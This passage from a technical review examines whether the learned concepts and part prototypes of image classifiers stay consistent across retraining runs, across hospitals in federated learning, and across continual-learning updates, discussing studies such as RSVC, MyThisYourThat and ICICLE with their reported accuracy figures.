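The main comparison avoids this problem by using all of the second network's features instead of its concepts. A regression predicts the first network's coefficients for a concept as a weighted sum of the second network's features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. RSVC then correlates the predicted coefficients with the actual ones on new pictures. A correlation near 1 means the concept can be recovered from the second network's features. The comparison runs in both directions, because either network may lack something the other has.

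Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RSVC on a difference they had created themselves. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on NABirds, a collection of North American bird photographs, after pasting a small pink square onto some of the pictures. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, so it helped to identify the species. For the other, it appeared on half the pictures of all species, so it didn't help. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network, but predicting that concept from the second network's features gave a correlation of about 0. Two other eider concepts, the black-and-white plumage and the water, had very high correlations, so the low score was specific to the square.

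### What real networks share

Three of the four real pairs were trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 (70.6% and 79.8% accurate), a small and a large vision transformer (81.3% and 85.8%), and ResNet-50 and the small transformer. The fourth pair was two transformers of the same size, one pretrained with DINO and the other with MAE, both 71.2% accurate on NABirds. DINO trains a network to give similar outputs for different views of the same picture, while MAE trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture.

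Most concepts had a correlation above 0.6 with the prediction from the other network, but every pair of networks had exceptions. For ResNet-50's concept of hands lifting a barbell, the regression from the small transformer's features gave values that were too high for weight plates and too low for people. MAE's features cannot reproduce DINO's concept for the blue jay's tail, although the two networks are equally accurate. A specialist's note about the tail would therefore have no matching concept in MAE.

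The proportion of shared concepts depends partly on how many concepts RSVC extracts. When Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted 20 concepts per class instead of 10, the number of poorly predicted concepts rose disproportionately. The ten main concepts of a class are evidently easier to find in another network than the finer ones.

Random variation in training had a smaller effect than the type of pretraining. Two DINO networks fine-tuned on NABirds with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for DINO and MAE. The two DINO networks started from the same pretrained weights, as retrained ProtoPNets usually do. Two ResNet-18s trained on NABirds from scratch also had very similar concepts. Leaving 169 waterbird classes out of one network's training produced only a few dissimilar concepts, whereas adding pictures of cars to the training data produced many.

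### Whether the missing concepts affect decisions

A concept found in only one network may have little effect on that network's decisions. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore calculated each concept's contribution to its network's decisions, and then ran a replacement test. One concept at a time, they replaced the first network's coefficients with those predicted from the second network's features, rebuilt the first network's feature vectors and recalculated its class scores. As a baseline, they did the same with coefficients predicted from the first network's own features, because even those predictions are imperfect.

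The worse the second network's features predicted a concept, the more the rebuilt feature vectors differed from the baseline. The class probabilities changed only if the concept was important to the first network. Some concepts were both important and hard to predict, but concepts of medium importance and medium similarity accounted for most of the differences.

This shows that the first network depends on information missing from the second. It is weaker evidence about why the two networks disagree, because every output in the test comes from the first network. Showing that a missing concept explains a disagreement would also require checking that the replacement moves the first network's answers towards the second's.

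### Recoverable concepts and prototypes

A regression can recover a concept from a network's features even if the network has no prototype for it. Suppose a ProtoPNet's latent patches have two channels, one for redness and one for resemblance to a head. The latent patch for a red crown is (0.9, 0.9). The network's two woodpecker prototypes are (0.9, 0.1), from a red spot on the belly, and (0.1, 0.9), from a pale head.

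Suppose another model has a red-crown concept whose coefficient is always the average of these two channels. The coefficient is 0.9 for the crown and 0.5 for each of the two prototypes, and a regression on the channels recovers it perfectly. But the crown's squared distance from either prototype is 0.64, so ProtoPNet's formula gives a similarity of only 0.9, compared with 9.2 for a perfect match. None of the prototypes represents a red crown, so there is no prototype to attach the specialist's note to.

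The information may also not affect the decision, since a ProtoPNet's class scores depend only on the prototype similarities. RSVC measures how important a concept is to the network it came from, but not whether the other network uses it.

High RSVC scores therefore show only that two models could have corresponding prototypes. A low score is better evidence of a real difference, but it isn't proof, because a prototype's similarity is not a weighted sum of features and may capture something that the regression misses.

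### Matching single units

Comparing single units is a stricter test than RSVC's regression, and closer to comparing prototypes, because it looks for a counterpart to each unit separately. In Li and colleagues' four image networks, the share of units in one network without a counterpart in another at a correlation above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. The fifth layer, the last convolutional one, is the most relevant here because ProtoPNet's prototypes depend on a network's last convolutional features.

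Li and colleagues also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. Good predictions needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks learn the same small subspaces (sets of directions) but represent them with different axes. In the three deeper layers, predictions were poor even with every unit available, and they could not fully explain why. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) later compared subspaces directly and found that the same layers of separately trained networks were less similar than most researchers expected.

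RSVC's high scores in late layers are consistent with these results because RSVC's task is easier. It predicts only the ten main concepts of a class, and for ResNets it first averages each feature over all positions in the square. Li and colleagues tried to predict every unit at every position.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searches for units shared by very different networks, five that analyse pictures and three that generate them. It runs the networks on the same generated pictures, correlates the units' heat maps and keeps a pair of units only if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours. Grouping duplicates typically leaves about 50 shared concepts.

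For the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the shared concepts include a person's head, hand and shirt as well as the fish. A concept can therefore recur in many networks because it is common in the photographs, even if a specialist would not want a classifier to rely on it.

A list of 50 matches doesn't show how much remains unmatched. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted the shared units in pairs of vision models with up to 5 billion parameters and pairs of language models with up to 30 billion. The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has only about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion of shared units falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches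 and showed no such trend.

### One dictionary for several models

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions called its dictionary. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single autoencoder for three vision models, DinoV2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer, without changing the models themselves. At each training step, the autoencoder turns one model's features into a list of active dictionary entries, then uses this list to reconstruct the features of all three models. Each entry has a separate direction in each model's feature space, but training pushes it to represent the same thing in all three.

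More than 1,000 of the 6,144 entries were active about equally often in all three models, but they were active in the same places much less often. When an entry was active for DinoV2, it was also active for both other models in 27% of cases on average. The figure was 33% starting from the ordinary transformer and 34% starting from SigLIP. For roughly the 100 most important entries, it was between 50% and 80%. So even when training links entries by number, many of them still respond to different places in different models.

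Entries that were more often active in all three models also contributed more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. This is partly automatic, because an entry that is active more often overall tends both to be active in all three models more often and to contribute more to the reconstruction.

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an autoencoder for each model separately and matched its dictionary with the universal one. Only 23% of the universal entries for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for the ordinary transformer had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Many of the shared concepts thus appeared only with joint training across the models. Some universal entries were active only for DinoV2, including several for lines that converge in perspective.

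### Different random starts

Separate dictionaries can differ even when they describe the same network. Besides the pair of autoencoders that shared 42% of their features, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, shared only 30%. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

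Some of the missing features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. A specialist could have written a good note about this feature and been unable to use it after retraining.

Smaller dictionaries are more reproducible. In an experiment in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five runs that each learned 15 features shared an average of 93% of those features. ProtoPNet, with ten prototypes per class, is closer in size to these small dictionaries. But every autoencoder in these comparisons describes one fixed network, whereas retraining a ProtoPNet also changes the features that its prototypes describe.

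*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, from June 2026, compares 96 autoencoders trained on the language model GPT-2 and finds that a feature reappears in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappear in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than the earlier figures but doesn't refute them, because the model and dictionary size are different and the test for a match is less strict.

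The paper's more important finding is that removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. If the same is true of prototypes, those that contribute most to decisions should be the most likely to survive retraining.

The paper also finds that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same subspace, so the runs may represent the same information along different axes. This resembles Li and colleagues' conclusion. However, the subspace effectively spans about 60% of the available dimensions, so finding it again in another run is much weaker evidence than finding a particular feature again.

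Image classifiers can also group pictures differently between runs. According to *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023), three runs of a VGG-16 network formed clusters of similar quality, but the pictures in each cluster differed substantially from run to run.

### The missing measurement for ProtoPNet

No published study appears to have matched the prototypes of ProtoPNets trained from different random starts. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) list twelve properties of a good explanation. One of these, Consistency, requires identical inputs to have identical explanations, even after the model is retrained with a different initialisation or order of the training data. A single trained prototype network explains identical inputs identically almost automatically, because it contains no deliberate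 randomness. Nauta and Seifert leave measuring consistency between retrained networks to future work.

They do cite two partial checks. One compared distances between ProtoTree's prototypes in several runs, and the other found that ProtoPool's runs hardly differed in how classes shared prototypes. Both checks describe the set of prototypes as a whole, so two runs could give the same result even if every prototype represented something different.

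Retraining can change how many prototypes there are. In *PIPNet3D*, De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) adapted PIP-Net to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and trained it five times on different parts of the data. Each network began with 512 possible prototypes, and after training they had 10, 11, 5, 5 and 4. Balanced accuracy averaged 82%, with a standard deviation of only 2 points. At least seven of the largest network's prototypes have no one-to-one counterpart in the smallest. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of chance.

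A prototype may also recur with a different role. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which one prototype came to represent pandemics and disease in each of three runs. The prototype was in a different layer each time (1, 7 and 6), and interfering with it had different effects on the model's output between runs.

The closest direct measurement is in *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), which uses prototypes to explain a trained vision transformer's decisions about one class. It assigns each small region of a picture to the most similar of 20 prototypes. Ten can count for or against the class, and the other ten collect irrelevant regions. Tredowicz and colleagues trained the prototypes for beagles and for school buses from three random starts, and every run reproduced at least 97% of the transformer's decisions, with both outcomes weighted equally.

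They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match the prototypes of each pair of runs by their shared pixels. To get the chance values, they compared regions from different pictures of the same class.

| Agreement between two runs | Beagle | By chance | School bus | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (Jaccard) of all regions that count for the class | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Share of the overlap that belongs to matched prototypes | 73% | 29% | 87% | 35% |

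Agreement was far above chance, but the second row leaves out pixels that only one run counted. Multiplying the two rows gives a rough estimate that includes them. By this estimate, matched prototypes cover about 40% of the pixels that either run counted for beagles and 65% for school buses.

The school-bus runs divided the vehicle in nearly the same way, into roof, windows, lower body and wheels. For beagles, two runs marked much the same area of the dog but divided it differently, and one run's muzzle prototype had no counterpart in the other. All three runs used the same frozen transformer, so only the prototypes could vary. Separately trained ProtoPNets also have different backbones, so their prototypes will probably agree less.

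## Averaging prototypes across hospitals: MyThisYourThat

Proto2Proto needs a trained teacher, and matching needs two trained models. Hospitals that want to train a model together have neither, and privacy rules often stop them from pooling patient images. In federated learning, each participant, called a client, trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a server. The server averages the parameters and returns the result for the next round of training.

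Naumova, Devos and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to ProtoPNet in *MyThisYourThat for interpretable identification of systematic bias in federated learning*. Their server averages prototypes by list position, so global prototype 7 is the mean of every client's prototype 7. They also proposed comparing each client's own prototypes with the averaged ones, because if they look very different, some client's data may be biased.

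### What a common starting model provides

An average of two prototypes is useful only if both represent the same thing in the same coordinates. In the two-channel model from earlier, one prototype is at (0.9, 0.2). If a second client has an equivalent model with the channels swapped, its version of that prototype is at (0.2, 0.9), and the average is (0.55, 0.55). Averaging lowers the prototype's similarity to the matching patch from 3.9 to 2.2 in both models. Worse, averaging can make two different prototypes identical. If the first model has another prototype at (0.2, 0.9), the second model has it at (0.9, 0.2), and the average is again (0.55, 0.55).

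McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the same problem for whole networks in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the paper that introduced the term federated learning. They trained two small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and averaged all their weights. With different random starting weights, the average was much worse than either network, but with the same random starting weights, it was clearly better than both on the full training set.

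Naumova and colleagues' server therefore creates one ProtoPNet, including its random initial prototypes, and sends it to every client. Prototype 7, for example, starts as the same vector at every client. For the first five epochs (passes through the training data), the clients keep the pretrained part of the backbone frozen and train the two small layers on top of it. After the first averaging, they train the whole network and send their parameters again every ten epochs. Training ends after three or four rounds, depending on the diagnosis.

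This procedure does not force prototype 7 to keep representing the same body part at every client. The clients' prototypes may not have had time to drift far apart between rounds of averaging.

### Four clients from one hospital

The images come from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. Naumova and colleagues trained separate models for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pleural effusion (fluid between the lungs and the chest wall). Each model has two classes, with and without the condition, and ten prototypes per class.

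The researchers simulated the four hospitals by randomly dividing X-rays, all from Stanford Hospital, among four clients. The clients therefore don't differ in scanners, patients or imaging habits as real hospitals would, which makes averaging easier.

Naumova and colleagues tried two ways of sharing parameters. In the first, the server averages all parameters, including the backbone. In the second, it averages only the prototypes and the decision weights, and each client keeps its own backbone. This gives an attacker less information for reconstructing patients' images and lets each client adapt the model to its own data.

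*inDISCO* (Naumova, 2023), a master's thesis on an earlier version of the project, tested the second scheme on the same two diagnoses. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on ill patients and its accuracy on other patients. A model that gives every image the same answer scores 50%.

| Training | Heart, 2024 | Effusion, 2024 | Heart, 2023 | Effusion, 2023 |
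|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images in one place | 74.45% | 75.95% | 73.61% | 75.36% |
| Each client alone | 71.64% | 70.66% | 70.70% | 71.70% |
| Clients share all parameters | 74.14% | 74.08% | not tested | not tested |
| Clients share prototypes and decision weights | 63.74% | 63.76% | 70.85% | 74.53% |

Sharing the whole model recovers most of the performance that clients lose by not pooling their images. In the 2024 results, sharing only the prototypes and decision weights is about 7 or 8 points worse than not cooperating.

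### Why partial sharing may have failed

Mismatched feature spaces are a plausible cause. With full sharing, the four backbones are identical at the start of every round, whereas with partial sharing they start alike but are never synchronised again, so a channel can gradually take on a different meaning at each client. The server then averages prototypes from four slightly different feature spaces, and the result may not match any of them. Naumova and colleagues say only that the loss may come from exchanging part of the network.

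The experiment cannot isolate this cause, because partial sharing also adds a step. After receiving each average, the client projects every global prototype onto the nearest latent patch of its own training images, then retrains its decision layer. If the average is far from all patches, projection moves it a long way, and several prototypes may end up on the same patch. The server also averages the decision weights, which could hurt performance even if the prototypes matched perfectly. The lack of a shared backbone explains why partial sharing performs worse than full sharing, but not why it performs worse than training alone, since clients that train alone don't share a backbone either.

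The thesis results further weaken the mismatch explanation. With the same partial sharing and local projection, the model did as well as training alone for the heart and almost 3 points better for effusion. On 20 bird species, the scheme lost only 1.5 points (81.25% compared with 82.76%). The descriptions differ in some details, such as the number of rounds, but none of these obviously explains a gap of 7 points in one diagnosis and 11 in the other. Clients with separate backbones can evidently average their prototypes without a large loss, at least sometimes. Passing one public X-ray through all four backbones and comparing the latent patches at the same positions would test the mismatch explanation directly.

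The choice of scheme also affects whether a specialist's notes apply at another hospital. With full sharing, all clients receive the same network, so a note on prototype 7 describes the same calculation everywhere. Specialists at different hospitals will see different pictures of it, though, because an averaged prototype is no longer a patch from any image, and each client illustrates it with the best match among its own training X-rays. With partial sharing, projection also gives prototype 7 a different vector at each hospital, so the notes would need checking again.

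### An emoji and a chest drain

Naumova and colleagues then gave one of the four clients biased data, in two experiments. For the heart diagnosis, they added a small red emoji to the upper left corner of that client's X-rays of enlarged hearts. For effusion, they replaced the client's positive images with X-rays that show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to remove the fluid. This second bias could easily occur in practice, because doctors take an X-ray after inserting a drain to check its position. A model may then learn to recognise the drain instead of the effusion, and some of the patients with drains may no longer have had any fluid.

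The table gives balanced accuracy on the biased client's test images and on the other three clients' test images. The first and last rows are for the biased client's own model.

| Model | Emoji: biased client | Emoji: other clients | Drains: biased client | Drains: other clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased client alone | 100.0% | 50.0% | 73.22% | 50.37% |
| All parameters shared | 61.53% | 55.85% | 49.72% | 50.01% |
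| Prototypes and decision weights shared | 89.80% | 50.0% | 64.81% | 49.87% |

When trained alone, the biased client learns the emoji shortcut perfectly and nothing else. In the thesis's version of this experiment, the 50% arises because the model classified every X-ray without an emoji as negative, so it missed every enlarged heart among them. The pattern is similar for drains, though they are harder to recognise.

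When one of the four clients has bad data, the fully shared models lose more accuracy than one might expect. For the three clients with clean data, accuracy falls from about 74% to 56% on the heart diagnosis and to chance on effusion. All three would have done far better by training alone.

### What each client sees

To look for bias, each client runs its local model and the global model on its own test X-rays, and draws the region that best matches the prototypes of each. Nobody has to send an image to anyone else. These are the regions in the fully shared models' examples:

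| Bias | Biased client: local, then global | Other clients: local, then global |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | emoji, then heart | heart, then heart |
| Chest drains | upper chest, then upper chest | lower lungs, then upper chest |

In the emoji case, the biased client can spot the problem by comparing prototypes. Its local prototype marks the emoji and the global one marks the heart, so it can see that its model has learned something the others' have not. In the drain case, the biased client sees hardly any difference, while the other clients see that the global prototype has moved from the bottom of the lungs, where fluid collects, to the upper chest. A difference therefore suggests that the clients' data are inconsistent, but it doesn't identify the client at fault. A specialist who knows where fluid collects can usually work that out from the picture.

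In the emoji case, the three clean clients fare worst. Their local and global prototypes both correctly mark the heart, but the global model performs only slightly better than chance. Naumova and colleagues write that averaging completely levels out the effect of the bias. That may be true of the position of these prototypes, but the accuracy figures show that it is not true of the model as a whole.

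One reason may be that the decision also depends on the prototypes of the negative class. Naumova and colleagues found that adding the emoji to positive images moved some negative prototypes to the same upper corner, presumably because an empty corner had become evidence of a normal heart. A client that inspects only the positive prototypes would miss this. The averaged decision weights could also be wrong, or the backbone could have changed so that the heart patch is still the nearest one but no longer distinguishes a large heart from a normal one. Swapping in the prototypes, decision weights and backbone from an unbiased federation, one at a time, would show which of them caused the damage.

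The drain result is similarly puzzling. Naumova and colleagues suggest that drains also occur in the other clients' images, which would let a drain prototype dominate the global model. But a model that recognised drains should do well on the biased client's test images, and the global model scores 49.72% on them. The prototypes mark the region where drains are common but don't usefully help the model detect them.

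The clean clients' best and simplest warning sign is a global model that does worse on their own test images than the model they trained alone. Naumova and colleagues also list this sign. The prototypes are more useful for finding out what went wrong. In the emoji case, only the biased client can see this in the prototypes, unless the clients agree to exchange their local models.

### Measuring the difference

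A visual comparison depends on the viewer, and the article sets no threshold for a "large" difference. Naumova's thesis also measured the distance between each client's local and global prototypes. The distances were much larger for the biased client than for the others, and she suggests that clients could send these distances to the server to help find the source of the bias.

Simple arithmetic supports this idea when only one client differs. If three clients have the same prototype and the fourth has one at a distance of 1 from it, the average is 0.25 from the shared prototype and 0.75 from the fourth client's, which is three times as far. But the thesis kept the backbones separate, so a distance could also grow because one client's coordinates had drifted. It also rescaled the distances to run from 0 to 1, which hides their absolute size, since the largest would be 1 even if all of them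 were tiny.

Partial sharing reveals less to an attacker, but it also reveals less to the clients because it weakens the visual test. In the 2024 experiments, the biased client's personalised prototype still marked the area around the emoji, much as its local one did. This is partly because the client had just replaced each averaged prototype with a patch from its own images.

The experiments also don't establish how often the test would raise a false alarm. Real hospitals differ for legitimate reasons. Naumova and colleagues give the example of skin colour, which can matter for diagnosing skin disease. Their unbiased clients held random samples from a single hospital, so their data had almost no legitimate differences that the test could wrongly flag as bias. They call for trials with more clients, other kinds of medical images and a real clinical setting.

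Privacy also needs testing, because prototypes summarise patients' features. The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends attacking the shared prototypes to see whether an outsider can reconstruct images or tell whether a particular patient was in the training data. According to the survey, it is still an open question whether hospitals can share inspectable prototypes without revealing anything that identifies a patient.

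### Class averages under the same name

In much of the research on "federated prototypes", the word "prototype" has a different meaning. Tan, Long and colleagues (2021), in *FedProto*, define a prototype as the average feature vector of all of a client's images in one class. Each client sends one vector per class, the server combines the vectors for each class, and an additional loss pulls each client's class averages towards the combined ones. The clients can have different network designs and different classes. For example, if one client recognises the digits 2, 3 and 4 and another only 4 and 5, the server combines their vectors for 4.

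Class averages avoid the problem of order, because the label determines which vectors belong together. But like the class averages in Proto2Proto's few-example experiment, they don't show any part of a picture, so a specialist has nothing to annotate. *Deep Prototype Learning* makes the same criticism of the federated prototype methods it reviews in medical imaging.

Sharing a class label doesn't make prototypes' features comparable across clients. Prasad and Khan (2026) warn in *FedPAGR* that when clients' data differ, naively averaging class prototypes makes their meaning drift and leaves the classes poorly separated.

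When a class has several prototypes, their order matters again. *FedDP-PALD* (2026), a method for generating synthetic medical data, represents each class by several averages. Their numbering is arbitrary from one client to the next, so the server finds an optimal assignment before averaging them. MyThisYourThat could do the same with its ten prototypes per class, as long as the backbones still share coordinates. *FedDP-PALD* also adds noise to limit what the released averages can reveal about any one patient, but this privacy guarantee doesn't cover the model updates that clients send beforehand.

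### Sharing small adapters along with the prototypes

Ofosu Mensah, Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Prototype-Guided and Lightweight Adapters for Inherent Interpretation and Generalisation in Federated Learning*, found a middle way between sharing the whole backbone and sharing none of it. They give every client the same pretrained ResNet-50 and freeze it. After each of its four blocks they insert an adapter, a small trainable module that computes

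h′ = h + σ(h W_down) W_up,

where h is the block's output, W_down compresses it to fewer channels, σ is a simple nonlinear function and W_up expands it again. The clients share only the adapters and the part prototypes.

This design should keep the clients' coordinates much closer together. The frozen blocks are identical at every client and the adapter only adds a correction to h, so swapping two channels would require a large correction. A penalty also discourages each client from moving its adapters and prototypes far from the latest global values, and the server averages both after every epoch.

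Ofosu Mensah and colleagues tested the method on detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from five real clinical sites, four used for training and one for testing. Accuracy averaged 86.82% over the four clients. Adapters with the same kind of penalty but no prototypes reached 87.58%, so adding the explanations lowered accuracy by less than a point. FedProto reached 60.75%, and ordinary averaging of whole networks reached 69.52%. These are plain accuracies, and about 73% of the photographs from the five sites show healthy eyes, so a model that always answered "healthy" would beat both FedProto and whole-network averaging on a similar mix.

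It is less clear how much of the success comes from the adapters. Without the penalty, the version with no prototypes fell from 87.58% to 72.02%, and Naumova and colleagues' clients had no comparable penalty.

The clients' explanations agree only partly. On one retinal photograph, all four clients' prototypes marked almost the same area. On a separate set of photographs, clients 3 and 4 marked similar regions while clients 1 and 2 varied more, although all four classified between 93.9% and 96.4% of the pictures correctly. Ofosu Mensah and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can differ between clients, but they judged the agreement from examples. A score such as Proto2Proto's, corrected for chance, would measure how closely the clients agree overall.

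### Subspaces in place of single vectors

*Interpretable and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Subspace Representations* (ICML 2026) describes FedGraSP, which instead encodes part prototypes as subspaces and combines them on the Grassmann manifold, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. The clients send no image patches, and each can adapt its final layer to its own data.

A subspace has the advantage of not depending on the vectors used to describe it. Suppose two clients have found the same plane in a latent space with three channels. One describes it with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other with the same vectors after a half turn within the plane, (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Averaging the vectors by list position gives two zero vectors, which no longer span the plane, but on the Grassmann manifold both descriptions correspond to the same point. This representation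 suits the shared subspaces that Li and colleagues found in the early layers of separately trained networks.

The invariance covers only rotations within the subspace. If the second client's backbone had exchanged the first and third channels, its plane would contain the second and third channels instead, and the two planes would differ even though the models were equivalent. A method that combines subspaces therefore still needs backbones with common coordinates. It also gives the specialist something less specific to describe. A plane may contain one direction for the outline of the heart and another for its brightness, but any rotation of the two describes the plane equally well, so a note can apply only to the plane as a whole.

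## Keeping prototypes stable while a model learns new classes: ICICLE

The hospitals' models could have different prototypes because they were trained in parallel. A single model's prototypes can also change as it continues training. Suppose an engineer takes a network that recognises 50 bird species and trains it further on pictures of 50 new ones. The old prototypes keep their numbers, so the two versions' prototypes are already matched, but prototype 7 may respond to something different after the update.

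In continual learning, a model learns new classes in batches called tasks. The best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which accuracy on earlier tasks collapses as the network learns a new one. *ICICLE* (Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2023) describes a second problem, interpretability concept drift, in which a prototype's similarity map for the same picture changes from one task to the next. The method adapts ProtoPNet to limit both problems without training on any pictures from earlier tasks, since privacy rules or storage limits can prevent people from keeping them.

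### An unchanged vector with a new meaning

In the two-channel model from earlier, the prototype for a red crown is (0.9, 0.2) and the crown's latent patch is (0.8, 0.3), so their similarity is 3.9. Suppose the same bird has an orange breast whose latent patch is (0.5, 0.6), with a similarity of 1.4 to the prototype. Training on new species changes the backbone, which now maps the crown to (0.6, 0.5) and the breast to (0.8, 0.2). The prototype's vector has not changed, but its similarity to the crown has fallen to 1.9 and its similarity to the breast has risen to 4.6. The heat map now highlights the breast, while the stored picture of the prototype still shows a crown.

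Rymarczyk and colleagues measure drift as the absolute change in similarity, averaged over all grid positions. For these two patches, the drift is 2.6.

Repeating the projection would give the prototype an up-to-date picture, but it requires training pictures of the old species. A strict ban on keeping old pictures would also rule out the crops that show users what the old prototypes represent.

### What the penalty covers

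While ICICLE learns a new task, it keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the task. It runs each new picture through both versions and adds this penalty to the loss for the old prototypes:

L_IR = sum over grid positions (i, j) of |s_old(i, j) − s_new(i, j)| · S(i, j).

Here s_old is the prototype's similarity map in the frozen copy, and s_new is its map in the model that is still training. The mask S is 1 where the old similarity is highest and 0 elsewhere. In the main experiments it keeps only one of the 49 positions, so the penalty applies only to the region of each new picture that most resembled the prototype before the update.

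Rymarczyk and colleagues took the idea from Proto2Proto, but ICICLE preserves similarities instead of copying latent patches from a teacher. The backbone and the old prototypes can therefore change coordinates together without penalty, for example by swapping two channels.

The penalty ignores the other 48 positions. In the toy example, if the crown's patch stayed at (0.8, 0.3) and only the breast's patch moved, the penalty would be zero. The breast's similarity of 4.6 would still exceed the crown's 3.9, so the heat map would highlight the breast instead of the crown.

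The penalty also uses only pictures of new species. If none of them has a red crown, it can only preserve the prototype's weak responses to other things. Changes in these responses barely affect the penalty, because ProtoPNet's similarity formula is nearly flat at large distances. Rymarczyk and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the backbone can freely change how it represents patches that are far from every old prototype. But it also leaves a prototype with little protection unless its feature occurs in the new pictures.

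ICICLE compares three versions of the penalty on bird pictures split into four tasks, without the method's other components. Accuracy was 50.7% when the penalty preserved the latent patches, 53.5% when it preserved their distances to the prototypes, and 55.9% when it preserved their similarities to the prototypes. In these tests, the model was given the task that each picture belonged to.

### Starting new prototypes and correcting for recent classes

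Each task gets its own prototypes, ten per class, and its own decision layer. A prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. ICICLE leaves out ProtoPNet's final training phase, which would produce strong negative weights between tasks.

Random starting positions work badly for the new prototypes, probably because many new species differ from the old ones only in detail. ICICLE therefore runs the new pictures through the network and keeps the half of their latent patches most similar to existing prototypes. It groups these patches into clusters, one for each new prototype, and starts each prototype at the centre of its cluster.

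| Starting positions | Accuracy, task known | Accuracy, task unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.9% | 28.0% |
| Clusters of patches far from old prototypes | 59.2% | 29.0% |
| Clusters of all patches | 62.6% | 29.7% |
| Clusters of patches near old prototypes | 65.4% | 33.5% |

When the task is known, most of the improvement comes from clustering. Choosing patches near old prototypes matters more when the model has to tell old species from new ones. Patches far from old prototypes often showed background, which can activate a prototype in any task.

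After an update, the old prototypes generally produce lower similarity scores than the new ones, and the model tends to predict recently learned species. In one run, after the second task, it still identified 74.0% of the first task's birds when it was given the task they belonged to, but only 8.9% when it had to choose among all 100 species.

ICICLE corrects this after the last task by adding a constant to the scores of each earlier task's classes. It chooses each constant so that 10% of the last task's training pictures would switch to a class from that earlier task. In one run, this raised accuracy on the first task from 2.8% to 23.3% and lowered it on the last from 57.5% to 48.6%. The average rose only from 33.5% to 35.0%, and another run reached 34.9% without the correction, so the correction mainly spreads errors more evenly.

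The correction also makes the scoring sheet incomplete. A woodpecker from the first task may now outscore a sparrow from the last because of a constant that doesn't come from any prototype, so the sheet should list that constant separately.

### Accuracy and drift

Rymarczyk and colleagues divided the 200 bird species into 4, 10 or 20 tasks and used a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. For comparison, they trained ProtoPNets with three established methods for reducing forgetting. EWC penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, LWF trains the new model to match the old one's outputs, and LWM also trains it to match the old one's attention maps. They also tested fine-tuning without any such method and a version that freezes all weights from earlier tasks.

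These are the average accuracies over all tasks after the last one:

| Method | Task known: 4, 10, 20 tasks | Task unknown: 4, 10, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22.9%, 12.9%, 14.7% | 17.7%, 7.2%, 4.4% |
| LWF | 30.1%, 17.5%, 12.9% | 21.9%, 7.8%, 7.2% |
| EWC | 44.5%, 28.8%, 18.8% | 21.3%, 9.5%, 4.6% |
| LWM | 45.2%, 29.4%, 22.6% | 18.0%, 9.0%, 4.4% |
| Freezing | 56.0%, 53.1%, 45.2% | 30.9%, 11.5%, 7.8% |
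| ICICLE | 65.4%, 60.2%, 49.7% | 35.0%, 18.5%, 9.9% |
| PASS (no prototype explanations) | 77.5%, 64.7%, 51.8% | 39.5%, 23.3%, 13.9% |

ICICLE has the highest accuracy of the prototype networks in every column and also on cars. But all of these methods are still much less accurate than ordinary training. In Sacha and colleagues' experiments, a ProtoPNet with the same type of backbone scored 76.4% when it learned all 200 species together.

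Rymarczyk and colleagues measured drift by comparing the region each prototype highlighted when the model first learned it with the region it highlighted after later tasks. The last column of the next table gives the average Jaccard similarity of these regions in the four-task experiment. The other columns give accuracy on each task's species after all four tasks, when the model is told which task each image belongs to.

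| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Overlap of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 75.9% | 0.15 |
| EWC | 24.4% | 37.8% | 53.9% | 60.2% | 0.33 |
| LWM | 19.5% | 41.2% | 43.0% | 77.2% | 0.33 |
| ICICLE | 52.3% | 66.3% | 70.9% | 72.3% | 0.73 |
| Freezing | 80.6% | 46.2% | 51.7% | 45.5% | no drift |

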